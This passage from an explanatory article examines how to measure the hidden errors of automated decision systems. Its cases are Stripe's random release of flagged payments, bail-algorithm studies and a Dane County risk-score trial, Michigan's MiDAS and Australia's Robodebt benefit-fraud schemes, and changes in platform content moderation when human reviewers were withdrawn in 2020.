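Manapat proposes letting a small random share of the flagged payments through and waiting for the chargebacks. In the example, the company might release 5 percent of the 1,000 payments the old model flagged. Of the 50 it releases, 30 turn out fraudulent and 20 genuine. Each flagged payment had a one in 20 chance of release, so each released payment counts as 20 flagged ones. In general, a released payment's weight is one divided by its chance of release.

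| Outcome | Released and observed | Weight | Estimate for all 1,000 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 30 | 20 | 600 |
| Genuine | 20 | 20 | 400 |

The company now knows that about 40 percent of the payments it blocks are genuine. It can also test the new model fairly. If that model would have flagged 15 of the 30 released frauds, it would have caught only about 300 of the 600 frauds. This weakness was not visible in the approved payments.

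These estimates come from a sample of only 50 released payments, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the number of frauds is roughly 460 to 730. Releasing 200 payments would about halve the interval's width but cost about four times as much.

A company can learn more from the same budget by varying the chance of release. The outcome of a payment that scores just above the threshold is informative because the payment could easily be legitimate or fraudulent, while a payment with the highest possible score is almost certainly a fraud. Manapat suggests releasing many of the payments near the threshold and perhaps one in 1,000 or 10,000 of those with the highest score. The weights then differ from payment to payment.

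In the talk's smallest example, Stripe can observe four payments. Two scored below the blocking threshold of 50, and each has a weight of 1. One of them was a fraud. The other two scored above the threshold and got through by chance. One was genuine and has a weight of 4, and the other was a fraud that scored 65 and has a weight of 5. Payments above the threshold therefore have a total weight of 9, of which 5 is fraud, so 56 percent of blocks are correct. The model catches 5 of the 6 units of fraud, or 83 percent. Raising the threshold to 62 would let the genuine payment through and still catch 83 percent of the fraud. Four payments are too few to base a decision on, but the same calculation works on a log of millions and can be used to test a threshold or a model that nobody has used.

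A company that has replaced its reviewers could also rebuild a human baseline. It could show some of them a sample of old payments, both approved and released, with the outcomes removed, and ask which they would have blocked. After weighting, their errors could be compared with the software's on the same payments. This works only if every kind of payment had some chance of going through, and if the reviewers get the same information and time per payment as they used to have.

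Two problems can distort the estimates. A single payment released with a probability of 1 in 10,000 counts as 10,000 payments, and Manapat reports that Stripe's estimates jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the 90-day window. The method also assumes that cases are independent, but a thief whose card fails may try it ten times in a row. Manapat addresses this by releasing or blocking the whole checkout session instead of each attempt.

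### Who pays for the released frauds

The company in the example knowingly lets 30 frauds through, which cost $3,000 if the average fraud is $100. In exchange, 20 genuine customers complete their purchases, and the company learns that it wrongly blocked about 380 others. Manapat imagines a risk team that allows $10,000 a month for this purpose. Whether that is good value depends mostly on whether the company acts on what it learns, for example by raising a threshold that blocks too many customers.

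The cost can easily fall on the wrong people. After a chargeback, the business that sold the goods has lost both the goods and the money, although the payment company chose to run the experiment. The payment company should therefore refund these losses, and it could exclude large payments. Cardholders, who never agreed to take part, have to notice the charge to get their money back. The thieves keep their profit. But if nobody measured the error, the system would go on wrongly blocking legitimate customers indefinitely.

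I think the practice is easy to defend for small, refundable payments, but it would be much harder to defend where the harm is permanent. No court would free defendants it considers dangerous by lottery, even though that would show what they do once released. Researchers who study bail have therefore had to look for randomness that already exists.

### Lenient and strict judges

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) uses the fact that courts assign cases to judges nearly at random. Lenient and strict judges therefore see similar defendants, but lenient judges release many more of them. Some of those released would have been jailed by a strict judge, so researchers can observe what happens when such defendants go free.

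Suppose, with invented numbers, that lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants, and 18 of the 90 miss a court date. Strict judges release 80 of every 100, and 14 of the 80 miss one. The strict judges jail ten more people and prevent four missed court dates. Now suppose an algorithm ranks the 90 defendants the lenient judges released and picks the ten riskiest to jail. If eight of those ten missed a court date, jailing them would have left only ten missed dates among the other 80. The algorithm would jail as many people as the strict judges but prevent twice as many missed court dates. The calculation uses only observed outcomes.

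In one of Kleinberg and colleagues' simulations, an algorithm could have reduced failures to appear in court by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9 percent without more failures to appear. Failure to appear is the risk that New York judges were supposed to consider, and it is what "crime" means in the headline figures. Simulated crime also fell in every category, including violent crime, and racial disparities were smaller.

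The method assumes that cases reach judges more or less at random, and that lenient judges are about as good as strict ones at noticing things the data leave out, such as a defendant's behaviour in court. If lenient judges are better at this, the people they release are safer than their files suggest, and the comparison makes the algorithm look better than it is. The lenient judges' cases can also test an algorithm only where it is stricter than they are, as with the loan officers D'Amour described. For people whom even lenient judges jailed, a simulation has to use the outcomes of released defendants with similar records, who may have been less dangerous in ways that only the judge could see.

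The economist Ashesh Rambachan later analysed 758,027 New York bail decisions. According to Courthouse News, he concluded that at least 32 percent of the city's judges made decisions inconsistent with maximising expected utility, meaning that they did not make the best use of the information they had for any consistent goal. An algorithm would be about 20 percent more accurate than judges at predicting who returns to court, but Rambachan stressed that replacing judges with one would not necessarily be better, because courts have other goals too.

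Disagreement between judges is unfair to defendants, but it makes these comparisons possible. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, makes a similar point about hiring, where inconsistent human decisions create something close to an experiment that an algorithm can learn from. Software that applies one threshold to everybody removes that variation. An organisation that automates completely may then lose its best way to find out whether automation was a mistake, unless it deliberately adds some randomness, as Stripe did.

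### A randomised trial of a risk score

Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges with an algorithm that would have replaced them, but courts usually give the judge a score and let the judge decide. The bail trial by Ben-Michael and colleagues tested that arrangement in Dane County, Wisconsin. There, a judicial officer decides at a first hearing whether to release a person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to demand cash bail.

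The score, the Public Safety Assessment, uses age and nine facts about criminal history. It rates the risks of missing court and of committing a new crime from 1 to 6, and flags a raised risk of violent crime. A fixed formula combines these ratings with local policy to recommend a signature bond or cash bail. The researchers computed a recommendation for every case but showed it to the judge for only a randomly chosen half. The published analysis covers 1,891 first arrests, about 40 percent of the cases in the trial.

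An earlier version by Ben-Michael and colleagues gives the number of times that judge and score agreed.

| Judge's decision and score's recommendation | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Judge signature bond, score cash bail | 195 | 162 |
| Judge cash bail, score signature bond | 89 | 70 |
| Both cash bail | 149 | 173 |

Seeing the score made the judge agree with it more often, in 76 percent of cases instead of 70. The judge demanded cash bail in about 25 percent of cases with or without the score. Following the recommendation automatically would have raised that to about 36 percent.

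### How the trial gets around the hidden outcomes

Randomising whether the judge gets the score doesn't reveal what the people given cash bail would have done on a signature bond, so the judge's total number of mistakes is unknown both with and without the score. But the trial can measure the difference between those two totals.

Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and the same unknown number in each would commit no new crime if released on a signature bond. Random assignment makes those numbers equal on average. If 560 of these people get a signature bond in the group without the score and 575 do in the group with it, 15 fewer people in the second group face cash bail unnecessarily, whether the unknown number is 700 or 800. The other kind of mistake, a signature bond followed by a new crime, is visible in both groups.

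The researchers found no statistically significant difference in either kind of mistake, or in the two combined. They call their estimates relatively precise, but according to a calculation in the supplement by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, a trial like this with 2,000 cases would have only about a 30 percent chance of detecting a change of five percentage points in the error rate. The trial makes a large benefit or harm unlikely, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

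Another difficulty is that the same judge decided both sets of cases. After months of seeing scores, a judge may start to apply the same reasoning when the score is absent, which would change the baseline and make the score's effect look smaller. The researchers restricted the analysis to first arrests partly to reduce the influence of one case on the next, but that can't rule out gradual learning.

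### What the score would have done alone

No group in the trial had its bail set by the score alone, so the researchers could only calculate bounds, the best and worst results compatible with the data. Where the judge's decision matched the score's recommendation, the mistakes were the same and cancel out in the comparison. In the group without the score, the two differed in 284 cases. In 195 of these, the judge chose a signature bond where the score recommended cash bail, so the outcome is known. In the other 89, the outcome is hidden because the judge demanded cash bail from people who would have been released under the score's recommendation.

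A rough calculation shows why this can be enough. About a quarter of the people in the study went on to commit a new crime. If the same was true of the 195, following the score would have meant unnecessary cash bail for about 146 of them. Even if none of the 89 people in the hidden cases would have committed a new crime, so that the judge was wrong every time, following the score would still have led to about 57 more unnecessary demands for bail than the judge made. The full analysis, which also uses the other group to narrow the bounds, found too that the score alone would have been harsher than the judge. For missed crimes, the difference was generally not significant.

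Whether harsher decisions are worse depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. The judge was clearly better than the score if an unnecessary demand for cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a new crime by someone released. Below that ratio, the data don't show which was better, and the score wasn't clearly better at any ratio between 0.01 and 100. The researchers' summary that algorithms performed worse than the judge is therefore somewhat too strong for readers who think a new crime is the worse mistake.

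The supplement also compares the judge with a rule of never demanding cash bail, the closest thing here to a no-service baseline. That rule does better than the judge once an unnecessary demand for bail counts roughly twice as much as a missed crime. So the people most inclined to prefer the judge to the score because they object to needless bail have almost the same reason to prefer no cash bail at all.

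The researchers gave the same case facts to Llama 3, a language model from 2024, and it too was harsher than the judge. This result is weak evidence of what current models would do, because it comes from one prompt to a model that newer ones have long since surpassed.

These findings contradict the New York estimates less directly than they seem to, because Kleinberg and colleagues let their algorithm jail only as many people as the judges did, while the Dane County formula recommended cash bail far more often than the judge used it. Part of the formula's poor result comes from the county's threshold, which a court could change without changing the score. A fairer test of the score's ability to rank people would have limited the formula to recommending cash bail in 25 percent of cases.

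The score might not have done well on that test either. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final results of the trial, which randomised cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. People with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people with low ones. New criminal activity occurred in 28 percent of cases with the score and 27 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The score had no significant effect on missed court dates, days in jail or racial disparities.

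Griffin and colleagues suggest a second reason, that bail itself had little effect. They estimate that only about 5 percent of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not under cash bail. The rest would have behaved the same way whatever the judge decided. If that is right, a decision can be "correct" in the first analysis, because the person would have committed a crime, and still prevent nothing. Better predictions could then make bail decisions more accurate without making anyone much safer.

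### Fraud that moves elsewhere

Unlike defendants, who don't choose their judge, fraudsters can choose where to attack. Random release covers only the payments that reach the company, so it can't show how many thieves have gone elsewhere. It also can't show what would happen if the company stopped blocking payments altogether. Thieves attempted the 600 frauds in the earlier example knowing that the company blocked suspicious payments, and they would soon attempt more if it stopped.

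Chip cards are the standard example. A thief could copy a magnetic stripe onto a blank card and use it in a shop, but a chip is much harder to copy. Stolen card numbers still worked on many websites, which don't read the chip, so thieves had a reason to move from shops to online purchases. A bank that counted only counterfeit cards would overstate how much fraud the chips had prevented.

Suppose counterfeit fraud in a country falls from $100 million a year to $40 million after the switch to chip cards, while online fraud rises from $100 million to $150 million. Counting only counterfeit fraud gives a gain of $60 million. Including online fraud reduces the gain to $10 million, but that may be too low, because online shopping was growing anyway. If online fraud would have reached $130 million without chips, only $20 million of it moved from shops, and the true gain is $40 million. The answer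 depends on an estimate of online fraud without chips, and the best evidence for that estimate would come from similar countries that introduced chips later.

More recent claims about automated fraud controls have the same gap. WhiteSight, a financial technology newsletter, reports that a new Stripe model trained on tens of billions of transactions raised the detection rate for card testing on Stripe's largest users from 59 to 97 percent. In card testing, criminals make many small charges to find out which stolen cards still work. The newsletter also reports that these attacks have fallen by 80 percent on Stripe while rising across the industry.

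That could mean Stripe has stopped the attacks and other companies have not, or that criminals now test their cards with Stripe's competitors. Both are probably true to some extent. The difference hardly matters to Stripe's customers, but it matters a great deal to cardholders, because a card that passes the test on another company's system is just as useful to a thief. As with the invented help desk, timing would help separate the two explanations, since displaced attacks should have reached competitors soon after Stripe introduced the model.

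The detection rate also needs checking, because calculating it requires knowing how many attacks went unnoticed. The newsletter also reports that the improvement brought no rise in false declines, which are genuine payments that the system refused. Those mistakes are hidden, so the claim depends on Stripe's method of finding them, which the newsletter doesn't describe. Random releases would provide the evidence if Stripe still makes enough of them.

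Fraudsters can also get past a control by persuading the victim to make the payment. If a bank's software is good at spotting strangers who log in to an account, a criminal can phone the owner, pose as the bank and ask for a transfer. The payment then comes from the owner, on their usual phone. Fewer strangers steal by logging in, but unless the bank also counts these payments as fraud, its customers look safer than they are.

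## Benefit fraud in Michigan and Australia: error rates and the number of people accused

Between 2013 and 2015, the US state of Michigan used software to determine that thousands of unemployed people had committed benefit fraud, and it later reviewed those decisions. The reviews separated cases decided by software alone from cases in which staff took part, so they provide a rare comparison between people and software. Australia's Robodebt scheme provides no such comparison, but it shows more clearly what happens when a government applies a faulty rule to far more people than before.

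### From a mismatch to a fraud finding

The $47 million Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) went live in October 2013. It compared what people on unemployment benefit reported with what their employers reported, and flagged mismatches. *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a 2020 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit against two of the contractors, describes how the system handled those mismatches. The software sent the claimant a questionnaire. If no answer came within 14 days by post, or 10 days online, it recorded a finding of fraud by default. People who did answer could still incriminate themselves by ticking certain boxes, even if they added that the mistake was unintentional. A fraud finding was supposed to mean that the person had intended to mislead, but the software could not assess intent.

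The agency then demanded the benefits back, with interest and a penalty of up to four times the amount. If the claimant didn't appeal within 30 days, the agency could take the money from tax refunds and wages. One of the plaintiffs, Patti Jo Cahoo, had received $7,095 in benefits and faced a penalty of $28,380.

Many of the mismatches arose only because employers reported wages by the quarter and the agency spread them evenly over 13 weeks. Metro Times' *Criminalizing the unemployed* (2015) describes a woman who started a job on 14 February. The software spread her pay back to 1 January, so she appeared to have been working while she claimed benefits. The agency sought about $2,200 in repayment and $9,000 in penalties, but a judge dismissed the case. Lost data caused other errors. According to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error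 Rate*, some records from the old mainframe apparently never reached MiDAS, and the software couldn't read certain documents that claimants had faxed in.

### Two reviews and two error rates

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped making fraud findings by software alone in August 2015. Its first review covered 22,427 of these findings and rejected 20,965, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The 93 percent error rate still widely quoted comes from this review. The agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports lower rates for a larger set of findings, made between October 2013 and August 2015. Small Business Association of Michigan's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* gives the total number of reversals.

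| Findings reviewed | Number | Reversed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone, first review (2016) | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
| Computer alone, final count (August 2017) | 40,195 | about 34,200 | 85% |
| Referred to an investigator, final count | 22,589 | about 9,900 | 44% |
| All findings without an appeal, final count | 62,784 | 43,928 | 70% |

The 93 percent figure is correct only for the first batch. Kohl's *Automated Stategraft* applies it to more than 60,000 findings, which would make at least 56,000 of them wrong, about 12,000 more than the agency reversed. If the 40,195 computer-only findings include the first batch, as seems likely, the agency reversed about 74 percent of the other computer-only findings. It had probably first classed some of these as staffed, because in early 2017 it counted only slightly more than 20,000 computer-only cases.

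According to the agency, claimants in most of the reversed cases had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. MiDAS may therefore have been reasonably good at detecting overpayments but very bad at identifying fraud. Claimants who had made an honest mistake had to repay the benefits, but a fraud finding could multiply the amount they owed by five.

### Were the staff better than the software?

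The court found that employees applied the same decision rules as the software, including the rule that an unanswered questionnaire meant fraud. Because the staff worked inside the same system, the gap between 85 and 44 percent doesn't isolate the effect of taking people out of the process.

Staff also had to use the automated system's rule of spreading wages over a quarter, which they had not chosen. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives a part-way count of the staffed cases, in which 6,872 of 14,454 findings (47.5 percent) were reversed. The rule accounted for 72 percent of those reversals, and so for most of the recorded "human" error. Excluding the reversed findings that it caused, the reversal rate would have been about 20 percent.

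The agency also didn't assign cases to staff at random, and its announcements don't explain how it chose them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a finding is wrong 90 percent of the time when the claimant never answered the questionnaire and 30 percent of the time when the claimant did, whether the computer or staff made it. If the claimant hadn't answered in 90 percent of the computer's cases but only 25 percent of the staff's, the computer would be wrong 84 percent of the time and the staff 45 percent. This is almost exactly the gap in Michigan, even though the computer and staff would be equally accurate on the same kind of case. If staff instead received the most confusing cases, the gap would understate how much they helped.

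The labels separating automated cases from staffed ones are also doubtful. An agency witness testified that an examiner had made the fraud findings against Kristen Mendyk, another plaintiff. But the case log has changes marked "batch", the term for automatic steps, and they were made seconds apart and between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. If the review counted cases like this as staffed, it made the staff look less accurate than they were.

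The 44 percent figure is therefore a poor baseline for human performance, because it describes people who worked with MiDAS and its rules, not the staff of 2012. It also covers only people whom the agency accused. Because of these selective labels, nobody knows how many frauds either the staff or the software missed. The figure does show that sending a case to an investigator was a weak safeguard as long as the investigator had to follow the same rules.

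### Fraud findings before MiDAS

Michigan never reviewed its older fraud findings in the same way, so their error rate is unknown. The surviving evidence suggests that staff made fewer false accusations and probably missed more frauds. CSG Government Solutions, a consulting company that helped manage the project, advised the agency to reverse a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination" because they thought it too punitive. CSG also recommended spreading earnings when neither the employer nor the claimant supplied usable figures. Unlike the older questionnaire, the new one did not set out the facts behind the allegation or warn people that silence would lead to a fraud finding.

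Michigan therefore changed its policy and its technology together. If it had adopted the harsher policy but kept the old computer, staff would also have wrongly accused more people. Comparing 2012 with 2014 can't separate the effects of the two changes, although the software let the agency apply the new policy on a scale its staff could not have managed. The agency cut that staff by roughly a third around the time the software launched.

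The number of accusations is better documented. *New unemployment system flags more fraud, but advocates say many are innocent* (Kruth, 2015) reports that the agency established more than 26,000 fraud cases in 2014, over five times the yearly average. If 70 percent of those findings were wrong, there were at least three and a half times as many false accusations as in an average year, whatever the old error rate was. For every 100 findings in an average year, there were at least 500 in 2014, of which at least 350 would have been false. Before MiDAS, staff would have made only 100 false accusations even if every finding had been wrong.

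Part of the rise was temporary, because the software also searched claims going back six years. An investigator would need to separate old claims from new ones to measure the system's long-run effect. The age of a claim made little difference to the people accused, except that older claims were harder to defend because many claimants had since moved house or thrown away their records.

CSG had already suggested the best feasible alternative, in which MiDAS would only recommend decisions and an examiner would review them. But under that plan, an examiner who disagreed with the software would have needed a manager's approval, so staff under pressure would often have found it easier to agree.

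### Income averaging in Australia

Australia's version, which began as a pilot in 2015, aimed to recover benefits from people who appeared to have under-reported their earnings as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), examined it, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) restates the main findings. The software took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by the 26 fortnights in a year and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the department demanded money unless the person could prove that they had not under-reported.

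Suppose someone earns $26,000 between July and December, loses the job, and claims benefits from January to June while truthfully reporting no income. If the employer's return doesn't give the dates of the job, averaging assigns $1,000 to every fortnight of the year, and the person appears to have hidden $13,000. This is the same mistake Michigan made with quarterly wages, but over a whole year. It most affects people with irregular work, including many people on benefits.

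Averaging and data matching both predated Robodebt. The department had previously used averaging only in limited circumstances, and often with the recipient's agreement that the figure reflected their real income, according to a Royal Commission passage reproduced by Self-Employed Australia. Compliance officers had also handled the cases. Under Robodebt, the software applied averaging whenever a person did not supply other information that the department accepted, and in most cases no officer was meant to take part. Accountants Daily's *Robodebt report casts doubt on legality of ATO data exchanges* quotes the finding that the department could now raise debts from tax data that neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed.

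The old process could therefore make the same error, but an officer or the recipient had a chance to notice it first. The Royal Commission's description does not include a count of earlier averaged debts, and without one nobody can calculate the old process's error rate.

Both processes failed a fixed legal standard, and that missing number could not change this, even if it showed that staff had been just as inaccurate. In September 2019 Australia's Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the averaging process did not comply with social security law. The US Department of Labor had found in November 2015 that Michigan's automatic fraud decisions broke federal rules, as the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan noted in a later ruling in the same case.

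### From 20,000 a year to 20,000 a week

Before Robodebt, data matching found roughly 300,000 discrepancies a year, and staff investigated the 20,000 or so that looked riskiest. By late 2016 the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, the journal of a lawyers' association. At that pace it would have sent over a million a year, about 52 times the number of cases staff used to investigate.

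That comparison exaggerates the lasting increase because it measures a peak week against a yearly average, and first letters against completed investigations. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* reports that 526,000 people received debt notices. Over a little more than four years, that is about 120,000 people a year, or six times the old number of investigations. Debts must have increased more than sixfold, since not every investigation had ended in a debt.

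The fiftyfold figure is still useful for showing how volume alone affects the number of people falsely accused. Suppose an agency decides 20,000 cases a year and falsely accuses people in 10 percent of them, or 2,000 people. If software lets it decide a million cases a year at the same error rate, it falsely accuses 100,000. To keep the number at 2,000, the agency would have to cut its error rate to 0.2 percent.

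Correct findings have also multiplied, from 18,000 to 900,000, so there are still nine recovered debts for each false accusation. But the capacity to correct mistakes seldom grows at the same pace, so each mistake now does more damage, even though mistakes are no more common per case. Suppose half of the falsely accused appeal and the tribunal can hear 2,000 cases a year. Under the old process, it hears all 1,000 appeals. Under the new one, 50,000 people appeal each year and 48,000 of them have to wait. Many will pay money they don't owe, or lose part of their wages, long before anyone looks at their case.

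Michigan's backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

The error rate is also unlikely to stay the same. The Australian staff had picked the riskiest 7 percent of discrepancies. If their ranking was better than chance, a larger share of the remaining 280,000 had innocent explanations, and even an exact copy of the old process would have accused more innocent people per case. For the people in those cases, the realistic alternative to Robodebt was no check at all. Some would have kept money they weren't entitled to, and nobody would have accused the rest.

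### Money lost to undetected fraud

Supporters of these systems argue that the old process let fraud go unnoticed and that automation recovers the money. In Michigan, the amount of fraud was disputed from the start. The state's Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, told legislators that people who were working had fraudulently claimed about $143 million in benefits in 2009. The nonpartisan House Fiscal Agency attributed $25.9 million, or 0.7 percent of benefits, to fraud, according to Metro Times.

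The defence has some merit. The final review upheld 18,856 findings, or 30 percent. The agency was making more than five times as many findings a year as before, so its sound findings alone were at least one and a half times its previous yearly total. Even allowing for the search through old claims, MiDAS probably uncovered fraud that staff would have missed.

But most of that gain was possible without letting the software decide alone. About 12,650 of the upheld findings came from cases that went to an investigator. Only about 6,000 came from the computer-only cases, where almost six findings were wrong for every one that was right. The agency could have kept the data matching, dropped the automatic decisions and avoided some 34,000 false accusations. It would have lost at most 6,000 sound findings, and fewer if staff had found time to investigate the strongest of those cases.

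The amount collected is a poor measure of success here. Kohl writes that Michigan's penalty and interest fund grew from $3 million to more than $69 million in about a year, but quadruple penalties increase the fund whether the accusations are true or false. The agency later had to refund $20.8 million. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that a court approved a further $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people in 2024. The Australian government cancelled every debt that relied even partly on averaging and promised to repay what it had collected. Some of those debts belonged to people who really had been overpaid, so the use of averaging cost the government money it could have recovered lawfully.

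A cautious human process can also make errors, by missing fraud. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) reports that in 2018, after automatic findings had ended, it opened 4,506 cases of the kinds in which it often finds deliberate misrepresentation. They led to only $36,756 in fraud penalties. Lawmakers had cut the maximum penalty by then, but the total would have been tiny even at the old rate. Either there was very little fraud of this sort or staff were finding very little of it, and it's impossible to tell which from the number of accusations.

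Checking cases before paying benefits would avoid much of this dilemma. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates such a design for SNAP, the US food-benefit programme. An AI system flags likely errors, a reviewer spends five minutes on each flag, and the original caseworker corrects the confirmed ones. The simulation assumes that 80 percent of flags are right. After MiDAS, no agency should take that accuracy for granted. Still, a wrong flag wastes five minutes of a reviewer's time, and nobody has to establish what the claimant intended.

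### What appeals caught and missed

Michigan's appeals gave an early and fairly accurate warning about the agency's fraud findings. The state audit that FOX 17 describes found that judges upheld the agency in only 8 percent of fraud appeals, against 21 percent of other cases. The later review upheld 15 percent of the computer-only findings that nobody had appealed, so these were only somewhat sounder, even though people who know they did nothing wrong have more reason to appeal.

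Appeals also revealed why findings were wrong, which an error rate can't show. According to Government Technology, a judge in April 2014 blamed a false finding on a "glitch in the agency's new MiDAS system". The agency switched off the automatic decisions more than 15 months later. An official who had read a few dozen rulings together could have found the fault in spring 2014.

Yet appeals resolved only 4,955 cases, about 7 percent of the total. The agency later reversed nearly nine times as many findings in which the claimant had never appealed. Many of these people had probably never heard of the accusation. Kruth describes an electrician, David Vela, who learned of his when his weekly pay dropped by a quarter. The agency had sent the finding to the wrong address two years earlier. Because of a wrong address, a claimant could fail to answer the questionnaire, which counted as fraud, and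 then miss the 30-day deadline for an appeal. The people most exposed to a false finding were therefore among the least likely to contest it. Appeals also provide no evidence about missed fraud, because only people who had been accused could appeal.

Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that Australia's scheme continued until 2019 despite numerous first-tier tribunal decisions rejecting income averaging. A ruling could clear one person's debt, but the department kept applying the same rule to everyone else. The Royal Commission recommended that the tribunal's successor publish first-instance decisions with significant legal conclusions, so that other people with averaged debts could find them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded in April 2017 that the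 scheme was operating lawfully. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that a senior official intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation.

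## Content moderation: what happened when human reviewers were withdrawn, and what platforms claim now

Michigan changed its rules and its software together, so nobody can tell how much difference its staff had made. Social media platforms came closer to a test of this in March 2020, when YouTube, Facebook and others sent content reviewers home because of the pandemic and relied more on software.

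Reviewers decide whether a post or video breaks a platform's rules. They can err by leaving up something harmful, such as a terrorist group's recruitment video, or by taking down something harmless. The platforms changed other parts of the process in the same months that reviewers were suddenly absent, which makes the period a flawed natural experiment (one in which an outside event, rather than a researcher, changes one part of a process). The platforms also published much more about what they removed than about what they missed.

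### YouTube: more removals and more mistakes

On YouTube, software normally flags suspicious videos and people check them. Reviewers clear millions of flagged videos every quarter, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). When few reviewers were available, the company let software remove many videos without a check, knowing that some harmless ones would be removed too. Removing only the videos that reviewers had time to check would have left more harmful ones up.

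Tubefilter (2020) reported the figures for late 2019, before the change. The removal figures for the next two quarters come from a later Tubefilter article (2020), and the appeal figures come from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. The last row covers a much later quarter and comes from Google's *Transparency Report*.

| Quarter | Videos removed | Appeals | Reinstated | Appeals that succeeded | Reinstated per 1,000 removed |
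|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2019 | 5.9 million | 109,000 | 24,000 | 22% | 4 |
| January–March 2020 | 6.1 million | 166,000 | about 41,000 | 25% | 7 |
| April–June 2020 | 11.4 million | 325,000 | 161,000 | 50% | 14 |
| Later quarter | 9.1 million | 369,398 | 46,372 | 13% | 5 |

The first row isn't fully comparable with the others, because YouTube changed how it counted appeals in June 2020 and corrected its reinstatement figures for late 2019, as Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* explains.

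Between the first and second quarters of 2020, YouTube's video removals rose by 87 percent and reinstatements nearly quadrupled. If creators whose videos YouTube wrongly removed were as likely to appeal and win as before, the share of removals that were mistakes roughly doubled. The true increase may have been larger, because creators had less reason to appeal. YouTube mostly stopped issuing strikes, which can lead to creators losing their channels, for removals that no person had reviewed.

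The number of mistakes is much harder to estimate. Judging by the 161,000 reinstatements and 164,000 failed appeals, at least 1.4 percent of removals were wrong and at least 1.4 percent were right. The other 97 percent could have been right or wrong.

The new process probably removed many more harmless videos than the previous one. But normal staffing wasn't available in April 2020, so it is fairer to compare YouTube's decision with the option it rejected, which would have removed fewer videos. The choice mattered most for violent extremism, where YouTube deliberately accepted lower accuracy and removals rose from about 260,000 to 921,000. Whether that was worthwhile depends on how many of the extra 661,000 videos broke the rules, and how many people would have watched them.

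### Facebook and Instagram: changes in both directions

Facebook (now Meta) also relied more on software, but some of its totals fell. Guy Rosen, a vice president at the company, published the spring and summer figures, and the digital-rights group EFF gives the earlier figure for child nudity.

| Content removed or restricted | January–March 2020 | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
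| Hate speech, Facebook | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | 22.1 million |
| Hate speech, Instagram | 808,900 | 3.2 million | 6.5 million |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Instagram | about 1 million | 481,000 | 1.0 million |

If the loss of reviewers had caused all these changes, the figures should have moved back as reviewers returned. Only the figure for child nudity did, falling by half and then recovering. *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* (Rosen, 2020) explains that the company relied heavily on people to review such material.

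Hate speech removals stayed high on Facebook and doubled again on Instagram. Facebook had been expanding its detection software into more languages since before the pandemic, so much of the rise may be due to better software rather than fewer reviewers. However, Rosen (2020) notes in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* that review capacity was still below normal that summer.

Facebook's figures for suicide and self-injury material seem to provide the clearest case for human reviewers, but the withdrawal of reviewers can't fully explain why Facebook acted on less of this material in 2020. According to Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020), Facebook acted on 5 million pieces in the last quarter of 2019, 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2020 and 911,000 in the second. Most of the fall came in the first quarter,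 when reviewers were still at work until March. At the previous quarter's pace, Facebook would have acted on about 3.3 million pieces in January and February alone, which is more than its total for the whole quarter.

### Removals, detection rates and appeals as measures of safety

Removals can rise because moderation improves, but also because people post more harmful material, the rules cover more, or the platform takes down more harmless posts. All of these were plausible in spring 2020. People stuck at home probably uploaded more videos, though YouTube's account of the quarter doesn't give the number. The pandemic also created new violations, and The Jakarta Post's *Facebook removed 7 million posts in Q2 for false coronavirus information* (2020) describes a category that had not existed six months earlier.

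Platforms also report a proactive detection rate, the share of removed content that they found before any user reported it. Facebook's rate for hate speech rose from 89 to 95 percent in the second quarter of 2020, and Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) reports that YouTube's software first detected 95 percent of removed videos. Facebook (2021) acknowledged that "our proactive rate doesn't tell us what we are missing". A platform could find 95 percent of the content it removes before users report it and still miss most of the harmful content on its site.

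The rate can even rise because reviewers are doing less. Suppose software finds 900 harmful posts and reviewers remove another 100 after users report them, so the rate is 90 percent. If half the reviewers leave and the rest remove only 50 of the reported posts, the rate rises to about 95 percent, although the software is no better and 50 more harmful posts stay up. This can't be the main explanation for Facebook's hate speech figures, since removals more than doubled, but it could explain smaller improvements elsewhere.

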